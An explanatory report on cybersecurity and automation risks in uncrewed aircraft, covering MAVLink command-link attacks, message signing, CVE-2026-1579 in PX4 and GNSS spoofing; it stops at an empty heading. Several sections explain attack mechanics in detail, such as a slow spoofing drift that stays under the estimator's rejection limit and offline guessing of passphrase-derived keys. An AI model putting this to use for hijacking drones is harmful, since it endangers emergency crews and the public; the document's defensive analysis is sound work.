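# Cybersecurity and AI risks in connected and automated uncrewed aircraft and other uncrewed vehicles

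## What uncrewed systems are and how connection and automation change them

An uncrewed system is a vehicle with no person aboard, together with the controller, software, communication links and support services it needs to operate. Some of these vehicles travel on land and others on or under water, but the most common in civilian work are small aircraft, or drones. A typical professional drone carries a camera and flies for about 40 minutes on one battery.

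Until recently, most civilian drones had one pilot, who stood nearby with a handheld controller and watched the aircraft. Police departments and power companies now also keep drones in weatherproof docks, launch them from a desk across the city and connect them to dispatch and mapping software. The aircraft do more of their own flying too. In *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* (2024), Sheh, Geappen and Harriss argue that more connection and automation bring new risks, from both attackers and the software itself, and that ordinary users have little guidance for handling them. Sheh and Harriss study drones for emergency services at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Geappen is an independent researcher.

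### Who uses them

Police, fire and emergency management agencies use drones to find missing people, inspect fires and crashes, and watch large crowds. *Drone Programs in Tennessee Public Safety Agencies* (Su, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found that 37 of the 73 agencies that answered its survey had a drone programme and 12 more planned one. National totals are much less certain. *Drone as First Responder*, a January 2026 brief from CJTTEC, a technology-testing centre funded by the US National Institute of Justice, estimates that 1,700 law enforcement agencies use drones. The University of Virginia gives more than 7,000 public safety programmes, so the two figures probably cover different things. In the newest model, called drone as first responder, a drone launches from a fixed dock in answer to an emergency call. In Sterling Heights, Michigan, one can be in the air within 20 seconds, according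 to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). These drones usually fly beyond visual line of sight, meaning that nobody on the ground can see them directly, and US agencies need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to do that. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026), an article for the digital-rights group EFF, reports that over 1,000 agencies got a waiver between April 2025 and February 2026, after the FAA simplified the process. Figures for earlier years are hard to reconcile, since an FAA representative put the total for the previous seven years at 976, while the trade site Police1 gives just over 50 for 2018 to 2024. A waiver is only permission to fly, and nobody knows how many of these agencies have a programme running.

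Electric utilities took up drones early. Their crews fly them along power lines and around pylons with cameras, thermal imagers and laser scanners, looking for cracked insulators, worn conductors and corroded hooks. Idaho National Laboratory's *Drones for Maintenance Inspections* (2026) names six US utilities or groups with large, repeatable programmes, among them Duke Energy and Florida Power & Light, but these programmes keep the aircraft within the pilot's sight. Inspection with no person in the loop, where a sensor on the grid dispatches the drone, has reached only the prototype stage in the United States. In Britain, National Grid already runs automated inspection flights from a remote control centre. US state transport departments also use drones to inspect bridges and survey roads. In May 2019 AASHTO, the association of US state highway officials, found that 49 of 50 states used drones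 in some form, but that figure is old and covers any use, not just bridge inspection.

Hazardous materials teams can use a drone or ground robot to read the warning placard on an overturned tanker, or to carry a gas or radiation detector into a building, before anyone in a protective suit goes near. Dominion Energy, a US utility, uses drones for inspections that would otherwise put staff in radioactive zones, according to Innovate Energy Now's *Utilities Are Turning to Drones*. Nobody appears to publish a count of hazardous materials teams that use drones or robots, so it is unclear how common the practice is.

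### From the operator's hand to the motors

A pilot controls an uncrewed aircraft through a ground control station, the device and software used to command and monitor the vehicle. When the pilot pushes a stick forward, the software converts the movement into a number and puts it in a message. Many systems use MAVLink, an open format, for these messages. A radio then sends the message over the command link, which carries orders to the vehicle and status reports back. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) lists the usual kinds of link as direct radio, Wi-Fi, mobile networks, satellites, and mesh networks, in which drones relay messages for one another.

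On the aircraft, a receiver passes the message to the autopilot, which consists of the onboard computer and software that estimate the vehicle's state and drive its motors. On most camera drones, pushing the stick forward requests a speed, say 5 metres per second. The autopilot compares that with its estimate of the current speed and calculates how far the aircraft should tilt. It then compares that tilt with the current one, calculates how fast to rotate, and sets a speed for each motor. The innermost steps repeat hundreds of times a second, too fast for a person, so even a "manual" drone depends on software to stay upright.

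On an uncrewed aircraft, a satellite navigation receiver (GNSS, of which GPS is one system) computes position. Gyroscopes measure rotation, accelerometers measure acceleration, a barometer measures air pressure to give height, and a magnetometer gives heading. Software called a state estimator combines these readings into one estimate of position, speed and attitude. The autopilot immediately uses this estimate to correct the motors. The aircraft also sends the estimate over the command link to the pilot's screen, which shows the position as a dot on a map. A false position can therefore mislead both the autopilot and the pilot, and a pilot who cannot see the aircraft may have only the camera picture to check the position against.

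Larger systems add cloud services, in which software on a company's remote servers plans flights, stores video or sends the initial order. They also add onboard computers. Sheh and colleagues mention a graphics processor for machine vision and small controllers that manage the motors, battery and radios. Each runs its own software, which an update or an intruder can change.

### Automation, autonomy and their levels

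People use "automated" and "autonomous" loosely, but the difference matters for judging risk. Automation means carrying out predefined instructions with only simple deviations, such as a robot stopping when it meets an obstacle. Autonomy means making decisions from the vehicle's own sensing and computation. A drone that flies a straight line between two points on a map is automated. If it steers around an unexpected crane, that manoeuvre is autonomous. It is more autonomous if it compares several routes by battery use and danger and picks one. At higher levels of autonomy, software may run much of the mission, for example by finding a person and deciding how to keep them in view.

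Sources on police drones sometimes use "autonomous" more loosely than the definitions above. CJTTEC applies the word to a launch triggered by an outside sensor, such as a gunshot detector. Under those definitions the launch is automated, because a fixed trigger sets off a fixed response, and autonomy begins only when the aircraft has to find its way. Police drone use may be moving from human pilots to AI-based autonomy, as EFF describes, but at least one prominent programme has not reached that point. Miami Beach police are testing a feature that lets an officer's body camera call a drone to the officer's position, but people still fly most of the department's missions manually.

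Two common scales rank autonomy by different measures. One, which Sheh and colleagues base loosely on a 2007 NIST framework, goes by what the software decides: low-level control of the vehicle, then a task such as reaching a point, then the whole mission. The other comes from the car industry, where the engineering society SAE grades driving automation from 0 to 5 by how much human attention the vehicle needs, from constant focus at level 0 to nobody present or on call at level 5.

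A level on either scale is meaningful only for a stated task and environment. Sheh and colleagues point out that nobody expects a level 5 car to handle an off-road trail or reverse a large trailer. Similarly, the same drone may need no supervision to hover over an open field on a calm day but may need a skilled pilot under a steel bridge, where the deck blocks satellite signals and the metal disturbs the compass. "Level 5 drone" is therefore too vague to test, unlike "follows a power line in daylight, 30 metres off, in winds up to 10 metres per second, with nobody watching". The stated environment should also include the people in it, because a buyer can learn little from trials with honest signals about how a vehicle behaves when someone is sending false ones.

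### Attack surface and security aims

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an unauthorised party could act on it. Sheh and colleagues compare it to a locked room, where most people check the door and windows but fewer think of the ceiling or air ducts. On a drone, the command link is the obvious entry point. Less obvious ones include the satellite navigation receiver, the receiver that picks up position broadcasts from other aircraft, the software update process, the phone attached to the controller and the dock. *UAS Cybersecurity*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats every point of connection as a potential target. An organisation's IT staff may struggle to monitor these points because their usual tools often cannot manage or monitor the specialised computers inside a drone.

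Security engineers usually have three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or orders, or insert false ones, without authority. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. In an office, confidentiality often gets most of the attention, and much of CISA's drone guidance is also about keeping images and flight records private.

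Failures of integrity can be worse for a moving vehicle, because it acts on its data immediately. Suppose a drone is set to hold 10 metres from a pylon, and a false signal shifts its position estimate 6 metres away from the pylon, with no other sensor to contradict it. The autopilot computes a distance of 16 metres and moves closer until the estimate reads 10, when the true distance is 4. More generally, if the estimate equals the true distance *d* plus an error *e*, and the autopilot drives the estimate to a target *T*, the aircraft settles at *d* = *T* − *e*. A better autopilot does not help, because it follows the same false estimate. The false position also affects the data the drone collects. A gas reading tagged with the wrong location could lead a hazardous materials team to put its cordon on the wrong street.

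Availability is also a safety concern for drones. Unlike a laptop that loses its network, a drone that loses its command link is still flying, with a draining battery and possibly over people. Engineers call this condition lost link and program a response in advance, such as returning home or landing. Whether the response is safe depends on where the aircraft is.

Leaks can harm people, even though a leak does not by itself make an aircraft crash. EFF describes leaked San Francisco police footage that showed how easily a drone can watch innocent people for minutes without their knowledge.

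### Two drones compared

*Autonomous Aerial Drones Connecting Public Safety*, a companion to the NIST paper by Sheh, Harriss and Geappen, describes an older and a newer arrangement. In the older one, data passes only between the aircraft and its controller, so anyone else who wants the pictures has to get them through the people holding the controller. In the newer one, the aircraft sits in a dock, carries one or more SIM cards and receives commands from a control centre that isn't near the dock or the emergency. The table compares the two arrangements. "Trust" in the second row means acting on something without an independent check.

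| | Hand-flown drone, private radio link | Docked drone, mobile network |
|---|---|---|
| Path of an order | Controller to aircraft | Control centre, often through a vendor's cloud service, then a 4G or 5G network to the aircraft |
| What it trusts | The paired controller, satellite navigation, its own sensors | Operator accounts, the cloud service, the mobile network, the dock, locations from dispatch, satellite navigation, its own sensors |
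| Who can reach it | People within radio range or with hands on the equipment | People within radio range or at the dock, anyone with a stolen login, and intruders or insiders at the vendor, the network operator or a connected agency |
| Who notices a fault | The pilot, who sees and hears the aircraft | A remote operator, who sees only what the video and status reports show and may be minding several aircraft |

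Real systems often fall between the columns. Many handheld controllers already have an internet connection for sharing video or controlling the drone through an online service. CJTTEC describes a first-responder programme in Brookhaven, Georgia, where the drones launch from two fixed sites but a pilot waits on the roof with them. Among the Tennessee agencies that answered Su and colleagues' question about integration, only 40% had linked their drones to other police technology. The market is moving towards the systems in the right-hand column, but they are not yet typical.

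### The two claims, and what counts against them

The NIST paper contains two claims that are worth separating, because either could be true without the other.

Connecting an uncrewed vehicle to other systems lets more parties reach it and lets harm spread beyond it. Sheh and colleagues write that entry points increase "exponentially" with each connected system, which is probably too strong if it refers to direct connections. Two devices have one connection between them, and eight devices that can all reach one another have 28, since *n* devices have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Direct connections therefore grow roughly with the square of the number of devices, though the routes an intruder could take through such a network multiply much faster. The spread of harm matters more for an agency that thinks nobody would bother to attack its drone. An intruder with no interest in the drone may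 pick it because it is the least protected device with access to the dispatch network. Criminals who lock up data for ransom will go after anyone they expect to pay, and some attackers only want disruption and publicity.

The other claim is that automation moves decisions to software whose errors are harder to foresee. Sheh and colleagues illustrate this with a ball-catching machine, which an engineer can either program with the equations of motion or train on thousands of throws. The trained machine may well catch better, because it learns the effects of air resistance and gusts that the equations may leave out. To adapt the programmed machine for Mars, the engineer only has to change the value for gravity. The trained machine has no such value to change, and even after retraining nobody can be sure that none of its behavior still depends on conditions on Earth. This problem is greatest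 for learned perception, in which a model trained on data recognizes objects or scenes. Much of a drone's autopilot is closer to the programmed machine, so the claim should not be applied equally to all automation. Any such error is worse at scale, because a bad human pilot endangers one aircraft, but a hundred drones with the same software can all make the same mistake.

Sheh and colleagues argue mostly from examples and reasoning, which is reasonable for an overview but leaves open how often the problems they describe occur and how severe they are. Uncrewed systems also have considerable benefits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. A beginner is less likely to hit a wall with a drone that corrects for wind on its own, although the correction can hide how hard the aircraft is working. At power companies, drones have replaced routine climbs and helicopter flights near live lines,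 and Idaho National Laboratory cites labour reductions of 40 to 70%, depending on the site. U.S. DOT's *Combining Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) with Advanced Digital Workflows* (2026) describes a New York State Thruway Authority trial in which drones cut the cost of one bridge inspection from $11,200 to $4,200. Extrapolating from small field tests, the authority projects that statewide use would cut highway workers' hours in hazardous conditions by about 60%. Drones can also protect people by arriving quickly. Brookhaven's drones reached the scene first on 72% of their calls in 2024, in 70 seconds on average.

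Those gains come mostly from automation and from having nobody aboard. Connection can also improve safety. Most drones share unlicensed radio bands with the public, so a police drone at a crowded incident competes with everyone else's devices. Sheh and colleagues note in the companion paper that a docked drone on a mobile network can get priority as emergency traffic. Its command link may also be more reliable than a private one.

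## Command links and who may give the vehicle orders

An uncrewed vehicle receives commands over a radio or a network, and it cannot distinguish a stranger's commands from the pilot's unless the pilot's are authenticated with a secret key that only its operators hold. PX4 and ArduPilot, the two main open-source autopilots, both ship without such a key set, so whoever builds or runs the drone has to add one or protect the link some other way.

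The link carries much more than steering commands. According to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, anyone who can send messages over an unprotected link can replace the planned route, change any flight setting, delete files, switch off the motors or run commands on the autopilot's computer. Ground control stations use all of these functions in ordinary work. False status reports can also affect safety. For example, an attacker can trigger an emergency landing by sending the autopilot a false battery reading.

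### Four ways a link can fail

Eavesdropping means an outsider reads the traffic on the link. For example, someone who can follow a police drone's position may be able to work out which house officers are watching.

An outsider can jam the link by drowning its signal in noise. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, add that attackers can flood the network with junk messages, which use up its bandwidth and computing power. Either way, the vehicle loses its link and follows its preset response. A ground robot beside a leaking tanker may stop, and then someone in a protective suit has to fetch it.

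Replay means recording a genuine message and sending it again later. An attacker who recorded a command to return home on Monday could resend it on Tuesday to pull a drone away from the pylon it was inspecting. Injection is more flexible because the attacker writes new messages and can choose which command to send.

| | Encryption alone | Authentication alone | Authentication that covers a timestamp |
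|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | Hides the contents | No help | No help |
| Jamming | No help | No help | No help |
| Replay | No help | No help | Prevents it |
| Injection | Unreliable | Prevents it | Prevents it |

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. It does not prevent replay, because the vehicle will unscramble a recorded message again when an attacker resends it. It is also unreliable against injection. With some ciphers, changing one bit of the scrambled message changes the same bit of the unscrambled order, so an attacker can alter an order without being able to read it.

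Authentication adds to each message a value that only someone with the key can compute. A recorded message already contains a correct value, so an attacker could resend it unless the sender includes the time and the receiver rejects old messages. The authentication also has to cover the timestamp, or an attacker could replace the timestamp with a newer one.

Cryptography cannot stop jamming. A stronger signal, a change of frequency or a second link may help. Jamming can also be the first step in a takeover. Shrestha and colleagues describe attackers who break the pairing between a drone and its controller and then connect their own controller. Authentication would block the takeover, but the pilot would still lose contact with the drone.

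### Inside a MAVLink message

According to MAVLink's *Protocol Overview*, a MAVLink 2 message begins with a marker byte, the length of its contents and some flags. Next are a sequence number and numbers identifying the sending vehicle or station, the component within it and the type of message. The contents follow, such as a requested speed or a battery voltage, and can be up to 255 bytes long. The message then has a two-byte checksum. The shortest message is 12 bytes. The sender's number doesn't prove who sent the message, because the sender fills it in and could enter any number.

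The checksum is meant to detect accidental errors. The sender calculates it with a public formula called CRC-16, which treats the message's bytes as one long polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and keeps the remainder. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. There are 65,536 possible results, so a badly garbled message has roughly a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

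A checksum catches noise because noise changes the message without correcting the checksum. A forger can write any order and use the same formula to compute a matching checksum. MAVLink's *Packet Serialization* describes an extra byte included in the calculation, which depends on how the software defines each type of message. MAVLink's developers added it after a few incidents in which a vehicle and a ground station had different definitions and misread each other's data. The definitions are public, so a forger can work out that byte too.

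### How signing works

In August 2013, a developer posting as lm (2013) asked the MAVLink community in *RFC* for comments on adding authentication. The developer thought encryption could wait because authentication would provide most of what matters for safety. A drone would accept commands only from its own ground station and could reject replayed messages. MAVLink 2 later added optional authentication, called message signing.

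MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* gives the details. The autopilot and the ground station both store the same secret key, which is 32 bytes long. To sign a message, the sender sets a flag in it and adds 13 bytes at the end. One byte identifies the link, six hold a timestamp and six hold the signature itself:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + contents + checksum + link number + timestamp)

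The plus signs mean that the sender joins the pieces end to end. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Changing one bit of the input changes the output unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the key from the output. The receiver has the key, so it can do the same calculation and compare the results.

An attacker without the key has to guess the 48-bit signature. Each guess has about a 1 in 281 trillion (2⁴⁸) chance of being right. At 1,000 guesses a second, finding the signature for one chosen message would take about 4,500 years on average. Forty-eight bits is enough here, though short by the standards of modern cryptography, because the attacker can test a guess only by sending it to the vehicle. Keeping all 256 bits would add another 26 bytes to every message. Even the short signature noticeably increases the load on a slow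 radio, since a message with 20 bytes of contents grows from 32 bytes to 45.

The timestamp counts in steps of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015 and must increase with every message. The receiver stores the latest timestamp from each sender on each link and discards anything older. It also discards messages more than a minute behind its own clock. If an attacker records an order to switch off the motors and resends it five seconds later, the drone discards it because it has accepted newer messages since then.

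Many drones have two links, such as a telemetry radio and Wi-Fi. One may run slower than the other, so each needs its own running timestamp. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* explains that if messages carried no link number, an attacker could record an order on one link and replay it on the other. The signature covers the link number, so the attacker cannot change it.

This protection against replayed messages depends on the drone knowing roughly what time it is. MAVLink recommends saving the timestamp at least once a minute. PX4 saves it only when someone installs a key or the autopilot shuts down cleanly, but PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* notes that most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery, so the saved time may be weeks old at the next start. A message recorded last week would then look new, and the drone could accept it, at least until satellite navigation or a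 genuine message corrected the clock. That gap is probably short outdoors, but its length in practice is unclear.

### What signing leaves open

By default, MAVLink provides neither confidentiality nor authentication, although Rout and Kumar describe it as providing both. Signing adds only authentication, so anyone in range with a suitable receiver can still read a drone's position, orders and planned route. An agency that needs secrecy has to encrypt the link underneath MAVLink, for example with an encrypted radio.

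PX4 also accepts unsigned heartbeats, the short messages devices send to announce their presence, and unsigned reports on the state of the radio, because some radios and other devices cannot sign. On links for traffic receivers, it accepts unsigned warnings about nearby aircraft as well. An attacker can forge all of these messages, though none is a direct order to the drone.

Keys cause more problems than the mathematics. MAVLink lets an operator make a key by hashing a typed passphrase with SHA-256, and *Add MAVLink 2 message signing support* (DonLakeFlyer, 2026) describes the same method in QGroundControl, a popular ground control program. The resulting key is always 32 bytes long, but it is no harder to guess than the passphrase. An eavesdropper who has recorded one signed message can use a computer to test likely passphrases against it without sending anything to the drone. The 4,500-year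 figure above does not apply to this attack, and a phrase like "firedept1" might be guessed in a few seconds. A randomly generated key avoids the problem.

Every device that communicates with the drone needs the key. PX4 stores it in an ordinary file on the drone's memory card, where anyone who picks up a crashed drone can copy it. An attacker with a stolen key can send messages that are indistinguishable from the operator's. If the whole fleet shares one key, losing one drone or tablet means replacing the key on every vehicle, and PX4 has no automatic way to do that.

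Losing the last copy of a key is also awkward, because the owner has to remove the key file from the card or reinstall the software through a debugging port. Roche defends this in *fix(mavlink): align signing with MAVLink spec and fix performance regression*, arguing that an attacker could also use any recovery method that worked over MAVLink.

A shared key also does not distinguish between people. A trainee's tablet that holds the key can stop the motors in flight just as the chief pilot's can. An agency that wants to limit some staff to watching must enforce that limit in other software. The PX4 project also cautions that nobody has audited its implementation of the signing protocol, although reviewers audited the protocol itself when its designers drafted it.

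### CVE-2026-1579

On 31 March 2026 CISA published *ICSA-26-090-02*, an advisory about the lack of authentication in PX4. Dolev Aviv of the aviation security company Cyviation reported the vulnerability, CVE-2026-1579. According to the advisory, if signing is off, anyone with access to the MAVLink interface can send any message, including one that opens a command line on the autopilot. The attacker needs no password and no help from a user. CISA lists emergency services, transport and the defence industry among the sectors that use PX4.

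CVE-2026-1579 has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and 9.3 on version 4.0. Both scores come from CISA, and *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, gives no independent score. The scores are for an attacker who can reach the drone over a network from any distance, which is possible if the drone has an open internet connection. If the drone has only a short-range radio, the attacker has to be nearby, and changing that one assumption in the version 3.1 formula lowers the score to 8.8. The scores do not measure how likely an attack is.

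CISA knew of no public exploitation when it published the advisory. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-1579*, a security company's tracking page, still listed no attacks and no public attack code at the end of October 2026. This is mildly reassuring, but OffSeq looks for attack traffic with its own sensors, which would be unlikely to detect a radio attack on a drone from nearby.

The CVE Program's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026) lists only one affected version, v1.16.0 SITL, which is a build for flying a simulated drone on an ordinary computer. But according to PX4's own guide, real vehicles have the same unauthenticated link. An agency that checks its drones against the record by version number could therefore wrongly conclude that they are safe. Nor is there a corrected version to install, since the remedy is to turn on message signing or secure the underlying link.

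### A flaw or a configuration choice

CISA classified the problem under the standard category "missing authentication for critical function". PX4's developers call the open default "intentional for development and testing" and say integrators, the companies that build drones around the software, are responsible for securing the link.

ArduPilot's *Security* similarly treats the ground station as trusted unless signing is on, and notes that the station can switch off a drone's motors in mid-air "as a matter of course". Most of the security reports ArduPilot's developers receive come from people who changed settings or sent invalid messages in a simulator until the vehicle crashed. The developers generally do not count these as security problems, but they want reports of bad data that makes the autopilot software itself stop.

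The developers have a good practical argument for leaving signing off by default. Signing needs a key, and if every copy of PX4 came with the same one, anyone could read it in the public source code. Someone therefore has to give each drone its own key and load that key into the ground station. Some operators don't need signing, because a properly configured encrypted radio authenticates everything on the link and keeps it secret.

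But the protection may not have been available to many users. In an old forum thread, *Message Signing In PX4*, a user named John asked whether signing was coming to PX4 and noted that a proposed version had been waiting since 2021. The reply suggested encrypting the connection instead. PX4 labels its hardening guide v1.17, one release after the version CISA named, so people flying v1.16 may have had no signing to turn on. QGroundControl's developers merged support for signing on 20 March 2026, 11 days before the advisory, so for many users "available but off by default" had been true for less than two weeks, if at all.

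PX4 has since changed some defaults, but signing still starts only when someone has installed a key. From v1.17, drones use MAVLink 1, which cannot carry signatures, only if someone selects it. Version 1.18, the stable release by early December 2026, made signing follow the MAVLink standard, so any ground station that supports signing can use it.

The new version also makes it easier to install a key. PX4 used to accept a key only over a USB cable, but it now accepts one over any link while the motors are disarmed. The first key needs no signature because the drone has no earlier key to check it against. An attacker who reaches an unprotected drone before its owner sets a key can therefore install their own and lock the owner out. PX4 advises owners to install the key over a trusted connection before they use the drone on any other.

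An open link is a reasonable default for a developer with an autopilot on a workbench. It is much harder to defend in a finished drone sold to a fire department, which may not know to ask about it. DroneDJ's *Major PX4 drone software vulnerability raises hijacking concerns* calls the remedy a simple configuration change. That is fair for one drone but optimistic for a fleet, given the work of handling keys. As a compromise, the autopilot could block takeoff on a wireless link until someone has either set a key or deliberately declined to. The integrator would still have the choice but would be less likely to overlook it.

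### When the link runs over a mobile network

A mobile network lets an operator fly a drone from across the country, with enough bandwidth for live video. It also provides some security. The drone's SIM card holds a secret key shared with the carrier. In 4G and 5G, the card and the network use this key to authenticate each other, and carriers normally encrypt the radio signal between the drone and the mast. An eavesdropper near the drone would therefore learn much less than from an unencrypted telemetry radio.

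The carrier, however, checks only that the SIM card belongs to a customer, not whether the person sending commands is authorised to fly the drone. Its encryption also ends inside its own network, and messages may then cross the public internet to reach the control centre. A drone on 5G therefore still needs signing or another form of end-to-end authentication.

If the drone's modem has a public internet address and the autopilot accepts MAVLink messages there, an attacker can be anywhere in the world, and programs that scan the internet for open devices may find the drone. The 9.8 score applies to this case. Many carriers put their customers behind shared addresses, which blocks most incoming connections as a side effect, but an operator can lose that protection by paying for a fixed public address to make the drone easier to reach.

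CISA and PX4 both advise keeping these connections off the open internet and behind a firewall or a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection between approved devices. CISA adds that a VPN is only as secure as the devices on it. An infected laptop inside the VPN can send orders to the drone, and a captured drone might let an attacker reach the control station.

A drone that follows the MAVLink rules discards any signed message older than the last one. This can cause it to lose messages sent over the internet, which may take different routes and arrive out of order. One suggestion in the ArduPilot forum discussion *Dropping signed packets on transports that don't guarantee packet order* is to accept messages up to about 10 seconds late. That would lose fewer messages but give an attacker that long to replay one. The strict rule is still better for stick movements, because a drone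 should not follow an old movement after a new one.

The operator also depends on the carrier. At a festival or a large fire, thousands of phones may compete for the same masts. Emergency agencies can get priority, as Sheh and colleagues point out, but a utility company inspecting its lines may not have that option. Carriers design coverage for people on the ground, so a good signal at the roadside does not guarantee one 100 metres up, and power lines often cross valleys with no signal. A storm that brings down those lines can also cut power to the masts when the utility most needs its drones.

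A second SIM card from another carrier is a useful backup unless both carriers use the same mast or power supply. A direct radio is a more independent backup, but the operator must protect it too. ArduPilot lets the operator turn on message signing for one connection and leave it off for another. If the backup radio accepts unsigned orders, an attacker within range can send orders through it even if the mobile link is well protected.

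## False satellite navigation signals and sensor readings

Message signing, which proves who sent an order, can't confirm where the drone is. Civil drones get their position mainly from satellite signals, which are easy to jam and can be forged. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow a planned route, stay inside a permitted area and return home.

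### How a receiver computes its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a repeating code, along with data about its orbit and clock. The drone's receiver slides its copy of the code along the incoming signal until the two line up. The size of this shift gives the signal's travel time, which is about 0.07 seconds for a satellite 20,000 kilometres away. The receiver multiplies that time by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite.

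The receiver's clock is cheap, and an error of a millionth of a second puts every distance out by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite:

measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

The receiver must solve for three position coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. More satellites improve accuracy. PX4's guide to its state estimator gives 14 satellites and a horizontal error of about 0.8 metres (one standard deviation) as typical for an ordinary receiver.

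Satellite navigation signals are extremely weak when they reach the receiver. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts their power at the antenna as low as 10⁻¹⁶ watts, well below the receiver's own electrical noise. The receiver can pick them out only because it has a copy of the code they carry.

The engineers who designed GPS in 1973 planned a military signal, which the US later encrypted, and a civil signal with published specifications, including its code. Any company could use the specifications to build a receiver, but forgers could also use them to imitate the signal. Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher at the University of Texas, told a US House of Representatives hearing in 2012 that civil GPS signals were like Monopoly money, detailed in design but with no protection against counterfeiting.

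### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite signals are so weak that a low-power jammer can disrupt reception up to 30 kilometres away, according to Zeng and colleagues. They also cite a test in which a receiver under strong jamming had a valid position only about 15% of the time. The autopilot can usually detect the problem because the receiver reports few satellites or none. The aircraft can then hold its height, drift with the wind or land, but it may not be able to return home, because that requires a position. Jamming both the command link and satellite navigation therefore also disables the usual response to a lost link, which is to return home.

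Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. The receiver then reports the wrong position while still showing plenty of satellites and good reception. In the subtlest form, the attacker first aligns the false codes with the real ones and makes them slightly stronger, so the receiver locks on to them without a break. The attacker then shifts the timing of the false codes, which moves the computed position. Cruder attacks either overpower the real signals until the receiver loses them and locks on to the false ones, or record real signals and rebroadcast them with a delay.

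Many receivers check whether the distance measured to one satellite is inconsistent with the rest and, if so, discard that satellite. This works well when a single satellite is faulty, but a spoofer can pass the check by forging all the signals so that the distances fit the same false position.

### How the estimator tests a reading

ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* describes how the state estimator combines satellite readings with those from the drone's motion sensors. The estimator adds up the gyroscope readings to get the drone's tilt, then uses the tilt to convert the accelerometer readings into acceleration north, east and down. It adds up acceleration to get speed, and speed to get position. Small errors add up as well, and within a few seconds the predicted position is too inaccurate to use. Satellite readings are noisy, but their errors don't keep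 growing, so the estimator uses them to correct its prediction.

The correction starts from the residual, the difference between what a sensor reports and what the estimator predicted. Engineers also call it the innovation, and OpenIMU's *Innovation / Measurement Error* defines it as the measurement minus the prediction. In one direction, with *z* for the satellite position and *p* for the predicted one:

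residual *r* = *z* − *p*

expected spread *S* = √(*σ*ₚ² + *σ*𝓏²)

new estimate = *p* + *K* × *r*, where *K* = *σ*ₚ² / *S*²

Here *σ*ₚ is the standard deviation of the prediction's error and *σ*𝓏 is the standard deviation of the satellite reading's error. If the prediction is more certain than the reading, *K* is small and the reading changes the estimate only slightly.

The estimator compares the residual with a limit, usually a few times *S*, before applying the correction, and ignores the reading if the residual is larger. Autopilots record the residual divided by the limit, so a ratio above 1 means the estimator rejected the reading. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* gives ratios below 0.3 as typical in flight with good sensors.

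### A jump and a drift

Suppose a drone hovers beside a power line and takes five satellite readings a second. The standard deviation is 0.6 metres for its prediction and 0.8 metres for each reading, so *S* is √(0.36 + 0.64), or 1 metre. The limit is three times *S*, or 3 metres. A real estimator works in three dimensions and keeps updating these values, but one direction is enough to show the problem.

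If a false signal suddenly moves the reported position by 50 metres, the residual is 50 metres, nearly 17 times the limit, so the estimator rejects the reading.

If the false position instead drifts at 0.5 metres per second, it moves only 0.1 metres between readings. *K* is 0.36, so the estimator corrects its position by 36% of each residual. The residual stops growing at 0.28 metres, when 36% of it equals 0.1 metres, and this is less than a tenth of the limit. After two minutes, the estimator has accepted all 600 false readings and its position is wrong by 60 metres.

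The false speed also passes the check, because the drift is 0.5 metres per second and the limit is 0.9 if the expected spread in speed is 0.3. The accelerometers could in principle reveal the start of the drift, when the satellite data imply an acceleration that the accelerometers do not measure. Humphreys told the U.S. House of Representatives that a false acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared might go undetected on a small drone, compared with 0.1 on a larger aircraft with better sensors. At 0.5 metres per second squared, the drift would reach full speed in one second.

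Meanwhile, the autopilot keeps the estimate over the chosen spot by flying the real drone the other way at 0.5 metres per second. The pilot's map shows a stationary dot. Other information could reveal the error:

| Source | What it shows during the drift |
|---|---|
| Accelerometers and gyroscopes | Almost nothing, since steady motion gives the same readings as hovering |
| Barometer | Nothing, since it measures only height |
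| Magnetometer | Nothing, since it measures only heading |
| Second satellite receiver nearby on the drone | Usually nothing, since it picks up the same false signal |
| Downward camera with a range finder | The ground moving past at 0.5 metres per second |
| Camera or laser scanner with a map | Landmarks up to 60 metres from where they should be |
| Person watching the drone | The drone sliding away from the power line |

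Even with the right sensor, a disagreement of 0.5 metres per second between the camera's speed and the satellite speed may pass both tests if the estimator only blends the two. The software needs to compare them explicitly or use an alarm that accumulates small residuals over time.

Even a sudden jump in the reported position may fool the drone if it lasts. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* explains that after rejecting satellite readings for about seven seconds, the estimator resets its position to match them. PX4 does something similar by default if it has no other source of position. Never resetting would also be risky, because after several seconds without satellites the drone's own prediction may be wrong, and the estimator could keep a wrong position for the rest of the flight.

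ArduPilot has another safeguard that may act before the reset. If any two of the position, speed and compass checks look bad for one second, a drone that is flying itself lands by default. ArduPilot's guide includes a log of a real flight where this happened, probably because of a powerful radio tower nearby. Landing stops the drone from flying off, but could put it down on a road or in a river. A false signal that changes only the position may upset only one of the three checks, which would not trigger the landing.

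### Taking over a helicopter at White Sands

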